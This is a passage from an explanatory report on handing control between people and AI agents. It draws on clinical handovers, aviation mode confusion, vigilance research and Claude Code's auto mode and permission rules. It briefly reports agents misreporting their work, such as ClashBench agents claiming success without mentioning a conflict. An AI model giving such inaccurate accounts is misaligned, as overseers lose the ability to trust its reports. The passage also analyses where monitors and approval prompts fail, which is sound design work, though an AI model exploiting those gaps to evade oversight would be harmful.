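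A randomised trial in Argentina found better handovers but no reduction in harm. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) tested a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units, which adopted it at randomly assigned times. Receivers repeated the main points in 87.6% of spoken handovers with the programme, up from 1.3% without it. Yet the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 patient days both with and without the programme. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26% fewer events to 34% more, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A reduction as large as the 30% in the earlier study looks unlikely in these units.

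Other results are also mixed. In a randomised trial in adult and other intensive care units, staff felt better prepared, but patients did not leave hospital or come off ventilators sooner (PSNet, *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*). In a later study of 32 hospitals, reported adverse events related to handovers fell by nearly half after the hospitals adopted I-PASS (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*, 2022).

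A fixed format quite reliably gets people to pass on more of the right information, but whether this prevents harm seems to depend on what else is going wrong. For agents, completeness is easy to enforce because software can refuse to end a handoff until every line of the form has an entry, though it can't ensure that the entries are true.

### When the agent's note is wrong

An agent might report that it bought the flights when the bank had declined the payment. It might leave out something that reflects badly on it, as many of the ClashBench agents did when they reported success without mentioning the conflict. Or it might have lost the information when the software summarised a long conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction not to delete emails.

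The software around the model can keep a log of each action and the website's response to it, so the record does not depend on the model's memory or honesty. But a log has gaps too. It might show that the agent opened and closed a cheaper hotel's page, but not why the agent rejected that hotel.

Bishop and colleagues tested how well software can combine a log with a worker's own account. They had 13 students play a game set on a simplified hospital floor. Each player had ten minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients in different rooms, interrupted midway by a two-minute memory puzzle. Nobody could finish in time, so every patient still needed something at the end. The players then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game.

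The game's log recorded where players went and what they picked up or delivered, but not what the characters told them. Only the players knew what a patient had asked for, and they sometimes misremembered it.

The researchers' software turned each log entry into a simple fact, such as "Lily is in Room 1", and a language model rewrote the player's report as facts of the same kind. The software then matched the two sets, working out details such as who "someone in the west hall" was, and marked each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or disputed. It also removed facts that later events had made obsolete, such as Lily's need for a medicine once the log showed she had received it. Finally, a language model wrote a short report from the remaining facts. The researchers call this process structured state reconciliation.

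They compared these reports with the players' own, with reports built from the log alone, and with reports from a model that simply summarised the log and the player's text. For each report they estimated how much searching it would save a successor and how much effort its errors would waste. The combined cost in the table is the searching still left to do plus three times the effort wasted through errors, so lower is better.

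| Report | Median cost of errors | Median combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own | 136 | 1,151 |
| Model summarising both sources directly | 180 | 773 |
| Structured, from both sources | 46 | 370 |
| Structured, from the log alone | 0 | 275 |

The structured reports from both sources would save a successor a median of 549 units of searching, against 159 for the players' own reports. The direct summaries would save a similar amount, but their errors would do about four times as much harm. These summaries repeated the players' mistakes and added facts that were in neither source.

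Adding the player's account to the log saved significantly more searching than the log alone, but it also introduced mistakes that the log could not correct. When each error was counted three times, the log alone did better. The researchers chose the factor of three by hand and based no statistical conclusions on it. A designer would have to decide how heavily to weight errors for each kind of task, because a wrong hotel address means an extra walk for the user, while a false "payment complete" could lose them the room.

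These results came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was already old when the researchers used it. When they repeated two of the conditions with a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.6-terra, the structured method lost its advantage. The median combined cost was 203 for direct summaries and 233 for structured reports, and most of the errors were gone from both. So with a current model, accuracy is no longer a strong reason to build the structured method.

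The better reason to use the structured method is that a reader can check the result. It keeps the source of every fact and a list of the disagreements, which a direct summary does not. The version in the experiment stored these but did not print them in the report, and Bishop and colleagues suggest printing them. They also never gave the reports to a successor, so they could only estimate the savings from the layout of the game.

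When an agent hands off control, its note replaces the player's report. The software can fill in "done" and "half done" from receipts and the websites' responses, and mark any line that is based only on the agent's claim. If the agent reports a payment but the log contains no confirmation from the bank, the user should see both the report and that the confirmation is missing. The agent must not be able to edit the log, for the same reason that it must not be able to delete a lock.

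Some of what the agent writes will be worth keeping even though no log records it. About 35% of the clauses in the players' reports were advice, such as dealing with one patient at a time, and the researchers' software discarded most of it. An agent might have learned that the hotel's website logs visitors out after ten minutes. The software should pass that on in the agent's own words, labelled as unconfirmed.

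### What the agent must do when it gets control back

In the travel example, the user looks at a map and sees that Hotel A is too far from the conference. They book Hotel B instead, for four nights at £430, and move the return flight to 15 May for a £40 fee. Then they press "resume".

If the agent just continued, it would go back to the payment page for Hotel A, and the user could end up with two rooms. It first has to discard its last screenshot and any click or form it had prepared, but it can keep its record of the goal and of what it has achieved, which is still useful. An experiment in *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, shows that some records stay useful longer than others. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5 a record of its last few steps helped a good deal in R, a statistics program where the agent mostly writes scripts. It helped only modestly in SolidWorks,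 a design program whose screen changes so much that the coordinates in old steps soon become useless.

Next the agent has to read the current state, including anything relevant outside the page in front of it. Hotel A's website still shows an unpaid reservation, so the agent will discover the change only if it also checks the airline booking and the user's receipts. The software can help by listing the sites and files the user opened while in control.

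Then the agent has to work out which changes the user meant to make. Suppose the airline booking now shows a new return date and a middle seat instead of an aisle seat. Comparing the booking before and after doesn't show which of these changes the user intended. If the agent has a record of the user's actions, it can see that the user picked a new date but never opened the seat map, so the airline probably reassigned the seat when the date changed. The agent should keep the new date and ask about the seat.

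Finally, the agent has to revise its plan. The flights and Hotel B come to £680, which leaves only £20, too little for the taxis, so the agent could look for a train. If a user's change conflicts with the original goal, the agent should ask before doing anything about it, since the user may have changed the goal. It should also state its new plan in a sentence or two, as in the receiver's synthesis from I-PASS, so that the user can catch a misunderstanding before the agent spends any money.

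### CowPilot's record of the person's actions

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) introduces a browser extension in which the agent highlights its next action on the page and explains it. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the action goes ahead. The user can also pause the agent and take over, and the extension then gives the agent a record of their clicks, typing, scrolling and page changes.

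Raw browser events include every stray mouse movement, which makes it hard to tell what the user did. A language model removes the irrelevant events and rewrites the rest as the kinds of actions the agent uses, such as typing certain text into a certain box, with a short description. When the user presses "resume", the agent receives its own past actions and the user's as one history. In one example, an agent could not find a discussion forum about space. The user opened the forum and resumed the agent, which then found the right post and its comments.

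On 27 web tasks, the agent alone succeeded 48% of the time, people alone 89%, and the two together 95%. Together they averaged 7.5 steps per task, including 1.1 by the person. The people were three of the researchers, who knew the system well, and the model was GPT-4o from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. With a much weaker model, the pair succeeded 81% of the time, less often than people alone. Ou and colleagues did not test the agent without the record of the person's actions, so it is unclear how much the record contributed.

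If the software records everything the user types, it will store passwords and card numbers and pass them to the model. For those fields, it should record only that the user filled them in. The record doesn't explain why the user did something, so an agent that sees the switch to Hotel B might later suggest returning to Hotel A if its price drops.

### The note on the way back

Few users will fill in a form before they press "resume", so the software should draft the return note from its record and let the user correct it:

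| Item | Note to the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Same conference and budget, now returning on 15 May |
| Done | Hotel B paid for four nights, £430. Return flight moved, £40 fee |
| Half done | Hotel A still reserved but not paid. Let it lapse at 18:00 |
| Not started | Airport transfers. £20 left |
| Promised to others | Dinner on 11 May still stands. *Lunch with a client on 14 May* |
| Uncertain | Whether the user accepts the middle seat on the return flight |
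| If nobody acts | The user has no transport from the airport |
| Needed from the agent | Book the transfers. *Keep Hotel B, because Hotel A is too far away* |

The software could draft everything except the words in italics, which the user added. The user arranged the lunch by phone, so it would not appear in any log on the computer. Without the note about the lunch, an agent might later suggest a cheaper flight home on the morning of 14 May. A single text box labelled "Anything the agent should know?" would be enough to collect both additions.

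### Testing takeovers and requests for help

*ProSoftArena* measures how much agents gain from human help. In one mode, an expert watches the agent, takes control when it makes a serious mistake, fixes the mistake and hands control back. In the other, the agent can ask for help by stating what it needs and why, and the expert then does what it asked for. The researchers tried both modes with GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL, an older open model, on tasks in the code editor VSCode.

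| Model and task | Success alone | Success with expert takeovers | Success when the agent could ask | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single operations | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5, complete tasks | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, single operations | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete tasks | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 0.2 |

Expert takeovers made a large difference, but they took a lot of the expert's time. On complete tasks with GPT-5, the expert stepped in about three times per task and spent 47.5 seconds at the controls, compared with an average of 83 seconds for experts doing tasks at this level alone. On single operations, the expert spent 16 seconds helping GPT-5, compared with an average of 15 seconds for experts working alone. The comparison is rough because the solo times cover all 13 programs in the benchmark, not just VSCode, and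 it leaves out the time the expert spent watching. Still, it suggests that some of the "collaborative" successes were largely the expert's own work. The experiment shows that an agent can often continue after a correction, but not how well it understood what the expert had changed.

The agents failed often but almost never asked for help. Both models are old, and newer ones may ask more readily. But if a person starts most takeovers, the agent will often have no chance to write a note first. An agent that has frozen or misunderstood the task also couldn't write a reliable one. The software should therefore keep the note up to date while the agent works.

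## Mode confusion, or being wrong about who is in control

A handover note helps only if the reader knows that a handover has happened, and the Interflug crew didn't know. Mode confusion can also arise without a handover, for example, when a user expects an agent to ask before sending an email and the agent sends it without asking.

### Modes, mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation may do and how it responds to the person. Caps lock, for instance, switches a keyboard between two modes. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in. It leads to mode errors, which are actions that would be right in the mode the person has in mind but are wrong in the actual one, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

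*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) uses "automation surprise" for any case where a system behaves differently from what its operator's mental model (their idea of how the system works) predicts. A surprise can occur without the operator doing anything. If an agent emails a client while its user thinks it is only drafting, the user's mistake is failing to stop it.

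*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, attributes mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, or being unable to predict what the system will do next. Showing the mode's name on the screen helps only with misidentification.

### What pilots did not know about their own automation

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods studied how well airline pilots understood the Boeing 737-300's flight management system. Pilots enter a route, altitudes and speeds, and the system flies the aircraft so that it follows them, changing modes as it goes.

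The researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. They had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average, yet 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. In the most common case, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent, the speed had drifted out of range, and the system had switched to a mode that could change the rate dramatically. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

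Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had an average of 1,011 hours on highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, through situations that earlier reports had suggested were confusing, and answered questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on less familiar ones:

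| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on? | 16 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would push the thrust levers forward again |
| Which mode indications will appear during takeoff? | 5 named both of the main ones |
| At what height does go-around mode become available during landing? | 5 knew |
| How can you leave approach mode once the aircraft has locked on to the landing beams? | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

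The question about approach mode matters because air traffic controllers might order a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft, leaving pilots no time to try methods that don't work. Seven pilots suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't.

Many of the pilots seemed unaware of these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods think pilots stick to a few familiar methods, so they rarely encounter what they don't understand. Some pilots could recite a rule but failed to apply it when the situation arose.

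A pilot who forgets a step when answering a question might remember it in a real takeoff, or might do worse under pressure. The exact numbers also come from a few volunteers and one old aircraft type. But the contrast between routine and unusual tasks is a warning for anyone testing an agent product, because users who complete ordinary tasks smoothly may still not know what the software will do after an error.

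### Why people lose track of the mode

Automation can change mode without a command when it reaches a target or detects a danger. People who track the mode by remembering their own inputs will then get it wrong.

The same input can also have different effects in different modes. In the Bangalore crash, the pilot missed a descent mode called open descent. One way to enter it was to select a lower altitude and pull a knob. But when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already selected, selecting a lower one was enough. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't realise the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact.

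Weak feedback makes both problems worse. On one aircraft, pilots entered either a descent rate of 2,500 feet per minute or a descent angle of 2.5 degrees on the same display, and the two entries looked almost the same. In the 737 experiment, the researchers simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance symbols disappeared from the main display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at it. An agent product that shows a label in automatic mode and nothing in its other modes would have the same flaw.

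Poor feedback also keeps people from correcting their mental models, since a pilot who misses a mode change can't learn what caused it. *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's overview of twenty years of research, lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes of mode errors.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. A captain in training was flying, an instructor was monitoring, and a third pilot was observing. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft was below the altitude selected on the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This changed the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not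 control speed, and none of the three pilots noticed the change.

The 777's autothrottle normally engages by itself if the aircraft gets too slow, but not in HOLD mode. *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, an article by Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, reports that all three pilots believed the autothrottle should have engaged and maintained the approach speed of 137 knots. The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

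The word HOLD had appeared in green in front of each pilot, but reading it might not have been enough. The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). Two classmates said that an instructor had specifically warned their class a few months earlier that hold was an exception. Many other 777 pilots the investigators interviewed didn't know about the exception either. Cox says that Boeing's manual was unclear about it and that the training slides left it out.

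The autothrottle's mode also depended on the two switches for the flight directors, which display guidance for the pilots. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) concluded that if both switches had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed mode and held 137 knots. The instructor turned each switch off, but never had both off together. A crew would have needed to know the system very well to realize that a display switch could affect the aircraft's speed.

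Mode confusion explains why the crew left the speed to the automation, but not why they failed to notice how slow they were. The weather was clear and the speed was on their displays, but nobody pushed the levers forward until 28 seconds after it fell below 137 knots. The NTSB's probable cause includes the unintended loss of speed control, poor monitoring and a late decision to go around. The NTSB lists the complexity of the automation and the crew's fatigue among the contributing factors. An agent's user could make similar mistakes by assuming that the software will block a dangerous command and therefore not reading the command.

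### Drivers who take control by accident

Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners of partly automated cars, 12 of whom owned Teslas. One driver said most of their switches to manual driving were accidental. The car needed steady pressure on the steering wheel to show that the driver was there, so this driver rested an elbow on the armrest to keep the pressure constant. But flinching and grabbing the wheel switched the automation off. This driver and another also switched it off by tapping the brake out of habit.

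Light force on the wheel therefore signals that the driver is supervising, while stronger force signals that the driver is taking over. The drivers in these accounts noticed that they had taken control, but a driver who didn't notice would expect the car to keep steering, perhaps through a bend.

Some cars also gave up control without a command. One driver described the system turning itself off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. Sixteen interviews can show that such changes happen, but not how often drivers are wrong about the mode. To measure that, researchers could ask drivers at random moments whether the automation is on and compare their answers with the car's record.

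### Comparing the software with the user's mental model

Designers can look for some of these problems before anyone uses the system. Rushby's example is an altitude error from a NASA simulator study. An airline captain had set the autopilot of an MD-88 to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed the setting that would stop the climb. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, leaving it with no instruction to stop at 5,000 feet. The aircraft reached about 5,500 feet before it levelled off.

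Rushby described the autopilot as a state machine, which is a list of modes and the events that cause changes between them. A second state machine represented a plausible mental model, in which the limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. A program then applied every possible sequence of events to both machines and looked for differences. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

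The same method works on a small agent with four modes. In *plan*, the agent can read files but not change them. In *ask first*, it needs the user's approval for each change. In *automatic*, it makes changes without asking, but a checking program blocks the risky ones. In *paused*, it does nothing. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, the software leaves automatic and asks the user to approve each action. Once the user approves one, the software returns to automatic. The user knows all of these rules except the last.

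Each of the two right-hand columns below is a state diagram, written as a list of arrows:

| Event | Software | User's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| User presses the mode key | Plan → ask first → automatic → plan | Same |
| User approves an action in ask first | Stays in ask first | Same |
| Checker blocks three actions in a row | Automatic → temporary ask first | Automatic → ask first |
| User presses the mode key in temporary ask first | → Automatic | Same |
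| User approves an action in temporary ask first | → Automatic | Stays in ask first |
| User pauses | Any mode → paused | Same |
| User resumes | Paused → ask first | Same |

To run the diagrams together, start both in plan and apply each possible event to both. This gives new pairs of modes, each consisting of the actual mode and the one the user believes in. Apply every event to those pairs too, and continue until no new ones appear. Temporary ask first agrees with ask first for this purpose, because the agent's next change needs approval in both. The search finds one way for the two diagrams to stop agreeing, shown here with one further step:

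| Step | Event | Actual mode | Mode the user believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Plan | Plan |
| 1 | User presses the mode key | Ask first | Ask first |
| 2 | User presses the mode key | Automatic | Automatic |
| 3 | Checker blocks three actions | Temporary ask first | Ask first |
| 4 | User approves an action | **Automatic** | **Ask first** |
| 5 | User presses the mode key | **Plan** | **Automatic** |

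After step 4, the agent can make changes without the review the user expects. At step 5, the user decides to stop reviewing and presses the key to select automatic, but this moves the software from automatic to plan. The user might then go to lunch thinking that the agent is working, when it can only read.

One repair is to remove the temporary mode, so that the software stays in ask first until the user selects automatic. The two diagrams then always agree for this user. But another user, who hasn't noticed that the software has left automatic, might want the agent to stop changing files and press the key once, expecting to go from automatic to plan. The software would instead go from ask first to automatic, giving the agent more freedom. Even an attentive user could make this mistake if the software changed mode just before the key press, as the MD-88's autopilot did.

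A separate button for each mode fixes this, because pressing "plan" always selects plan. A user can still think the agent is working when it is waiting for approval, which wastes time but doesn't cause unexpected changes.

Rushby also found that a fix other researchers had proposed for the autopilot removed the original surprise but introduced another, and that correcting the second exposed a third. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied this kind of search to mode confusion among drivers. They found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed.

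These searches count flaws in a design rather than mistakes by people. They depend on the mental model the designer writes down, which may differ from the one real users have. Rushby argues that a plausible model is enough, since the aim is to find designs that make errors likely rather than to describe a particular operator. The method also leaves out demands on the user's attention, so a design can pass the search and still confuse a busy user.

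### Mode changes in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode resembles the automatic mode in the example. A separate model checks the agent's actions, and in Anthropic's tests it caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the software returns to manual approval after three actions in a row are blocked, or twenty in a session. This switch gives the agent less freedom, so a user who doesn't notice it mainly loses time.

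Returning to auto mode is riskier than leaving it. According to Arantic's *Auto mode*, third-party documentation, approving one of the prompted actions resumes auto mode. The user may mean to allow only the action on the screen, but the approval also lets the agent take later actions without asking. This happens in step 4 of the worked example.

Auto mode also suspends some permissions that the user has already granted. Claude Code users can write "allow rules" that approve certain commands in advance. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Some of these rules are broad, such as one that allows any Python command, and a Python script can do almost anything. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside so that the checker can examine the commands. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

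A user with such a rule might leave auto mode to supervise the agent more closely, expecting to approve each command. But Python commands would then run without a prompt and without the checker that examined them in auto mode. The software could prevent this by listing the rules it is about to restore and asking the user whether to keep them.

The settings of helper agents can also mislead users. Claude Code can start a second agent for part of a task, and the user may have given that agent its own permission mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party blog post, reports that auto mode ignores this setting. If so, a user who set the helper to ask before acting would be wrong about what it could do without asking, even if they knew that the main agent was in auto mode.

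An update can make a user's correct mental model outdated. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans and displayed a notice in the product. Users who had chosen a default kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. But a user who had relied on the old default and dismissed the notice might still expect to approve each command.

"Deny rules", which forbid certain actions, apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. This makes them easier to understand, because users don't need to know the current mode to know that a rule is in force. Designers should make other important limits apply in every mode too.

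### Reducing mode confusion

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB called for a simpler design as well as better training. But modes usually exist for a reason. HOLD, for example, lets pilots adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, which older aircraft required. The best modes to remove are those that look like another mode but behave differently, such as temporary ask first.

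If the software changes mode by itself, it should announce the change. The Asiana crew's experience shows that a small word on a display is not enough. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, since people's eyes are often busy. The message should also give the consequence, because a user may misunderstand the name of a mode. "The agent has stopped and needs your approval" is clearer than "ask first". If the user is away from the computer, the message should go to their phone.

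A persistent indicator helps people who have missed or forgotten an announcement. Rushby tested this by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time, and a light that showed whether the altitude limit was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, no action led to a surprise. The result assumes the pilot always looks. An indicator of the current mode also doesn't show what the next input will do. At step 3 of the worked example, it would correctly read "ask first" but wouldn't show that approving an action restores automatic. Two buttons, "Approve this action only" and "Approve and return to automatic", would make the choice clear.

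The software should ask for confirmation before it gives the agent more authority. Pausing or restricting the agent should take effect immediately. Sarter and Woods discuss a stricter rule, under which people and machines would have to agree to every input, but they think this would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. Asking only before increasing the agent's authority would interrupt people less. The confirmation should also look different from an ordinary permission prompt, or users may approve it out of habit.

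## Why people who supervise automation stop noticing errors

Announcements and confirmation prompts work only if the person is still paying attention when they appear. People who watch a system that rarely fails tend to miss more of its failures over time. Psychologists have studied this since the Second World War, and their findings partly explain why users of AI agents approve commands they should refuse.

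### Mackworth's clock experiments

During World War II, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, recounts that the radar operators were well trained and motivated but missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

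Mackworth, who published the first results in 1948, replaced the radar screen with a simple clock. Its hand moved in regular steps over a blank white background and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Observers watched for two hours and reported each double jump. According to Gizmodo, the hand made about 12 double jumps every half hour. If it moved once a second, that was roughly one movement in 150.

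Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar pattern, with at least half of the eventual loss in the first 15 minutes. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, describes groups better than individuals, whose results rarely follow a smooth curve.

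*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth reduced or eliminated observers' loss of vigilance with a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a notice asking users to review each command carefully may not achieve much either.

### Missing a signal and declining to report it

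An observer who reports fewer double jumps may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that wasn't there. If $H$ is the share of signals the observer reports and $F$ is the share of ordinary events they wrongly report, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

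where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the observer tells signals from ordinary events. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they want before they report one.

Suppose an observer catches 85% of signals at first, with false alarms on 5% of ordinary events, and later catches only 75%. If false alarms have fallen to 2.2%, $d'$ is still 2.7, so the observer has only become more cautious about reporting signals. If false alarms are still at 5%, $d'$ has dropped to 2.3, and the observer has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events.

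Most observers make so few false alarms that researchers struggle to tell whether an observer has become more cautious or less sensitive. An observer who starts with two false alarms per 1,000 ordinary events can't visibly reduce them much further, so growing caution will look like a loss of sensitivity. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues argued that this explained many reported losses. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think Thomson and colleagues go too far if they rule out real losses of sensitivity in all tasks.

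Observers may also stop looking for a while, for example when daydreaming. When researchers reanalysed one large set of results with a method that allowed for such lapses, the evidence pointed to lapses rather than the fall in sensitivity that the results had seemed to show.

Reporting fewer signals over time can be a sensible response when signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe the psychologist A. Craig's analysis of 30 studies, which found that observers tend to expect too many signals at first, then cut back until they report about the actual number. A user who has approved 200 harmless commands has a similar reason to expect the next one to be harmless. This expectation is almost always right, but it makes the user less likely to stop at a harmful command.

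### Too much work or too little

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls. Overload theories hold that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which detection fell further when the task was harder or the observer had slept badly. But theorists often don't specify what the resource is. Some have suggested the brain's supply of glucose, though the evidence is thin.

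According to underload theories, people lose focus because the work is too dull. Observers report more unrelated thoughts as a session continues, and they do better when the task is more varied or engaging. Underload and overload theories could both be partly right if a moderate amount of work is best. In one experiment, performance declined over time under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although this result doesn't always replicate.

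Other researchers think people have the same resources throughout but direct fewer of them to the task. In the opportunity-cost model, people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing against the value of whatever else they could be doing. A developer waiting for an agent's next request usually has plenty of other things to do, such as answering email.

Both reviews conclude that no single explanation covers all the evidence. The psychologist Peter Hancock raises a more basic objection. He argues that researchers produce the decrement themselves by imposing a tedious task that nobody would choose. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that detection also declines in realistic driving and military monitoring. They mention an exception, a study in which the sensitivity of people checking mammograms for signs of cancer did not fall over time.

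The theories have opposite implications for design. If the supervisor has too much to do, the software should require less of them, but if they have too little, it should involve them more. Permission prompts, which ask the user to approve one agent action before it runs, could cause both problems, because a long shell command takes effort to understand and approving dozens of harmless ones is boring.

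### Complacency and loss of skill

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. It depends on trust in the automation, unlike the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in observers who had no automation to trust. A user can become complacent over weeks and remain so after a good night's sleep, which would restore someone who was only tired of watching.

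Supervisors can also lose the ability to judge what they see. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, operators lose skill and awareness of the situation as automation does more, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a developer who has let an agent write all the database code for a year might read a command attentively and still not realise that it will block every customer's order while it runs.

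| Problem | What gets worse | Typical period | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare events | Minutes to hours | Breaks, interruptions, feedback |
| Complacency | Willingness to check | Days to months | Evidence of the system's errors |
| Loss of skill | Ability to judge or do the work | Months to years | Regular practice without the automation |

All three lead to missed errors, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a ten-minute break won't help if the developer doesn't know enough about databases to spot the error.

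### Drivers who watch for what the car misses

A driver supervising automation that needs constant attention has much the same job as Mackworth's observers, because no takeover request tells the driver when to act. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers' detection would fall in the same way. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reported that detection in their simulator had fallen by 30% by the end of the drive, and that drivers also tended to react more slowly.

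Rice University (2019) describes a later experiment that DeLucia also worked on, in which 60 licensed drivers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes without having to steer, brake or accelerate. They had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from those that had stopped dangerously, sticking out into the drivers' lane. The researchers told them that the car could not detect this hazard.

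The drivers' accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the session. Even in the first ten minutes, they were right at best about 88% of the time.

A vigilance decrement seems to explain the decline at least as well as complacency, which DeLucia suggests in Rice Magazine may set in as people get used to the car doing the driving. These drivers knew that the car couldn't see the hazards they were looking for, so they had little reason to trust it to handle them.

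Drivers might do better on real roads than in experiments because a mistake could injure them, or worse because hazards are rarer there. In laboratory experiments, observers miss more signals when signals are less frequent. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) are particularly concerned about motorways, where a partly automated car leaves the driver very little to do.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

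In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review an agent's commands. The company used it to help argue for making auto mode, which includes an automated check, the default in Claude Code.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

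The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which one caught the command and the other didn't, and the rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
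| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, whereas at their overall rate they would have caught about 16. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous to both. A second reviewer adds less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

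The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The company infers that many users approve prompts by reflex and look at plans more critically.

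The approval rate is weak evidence for this by itself. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because people reject even safe plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different programming library. The figure suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch.

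### How far the result applies

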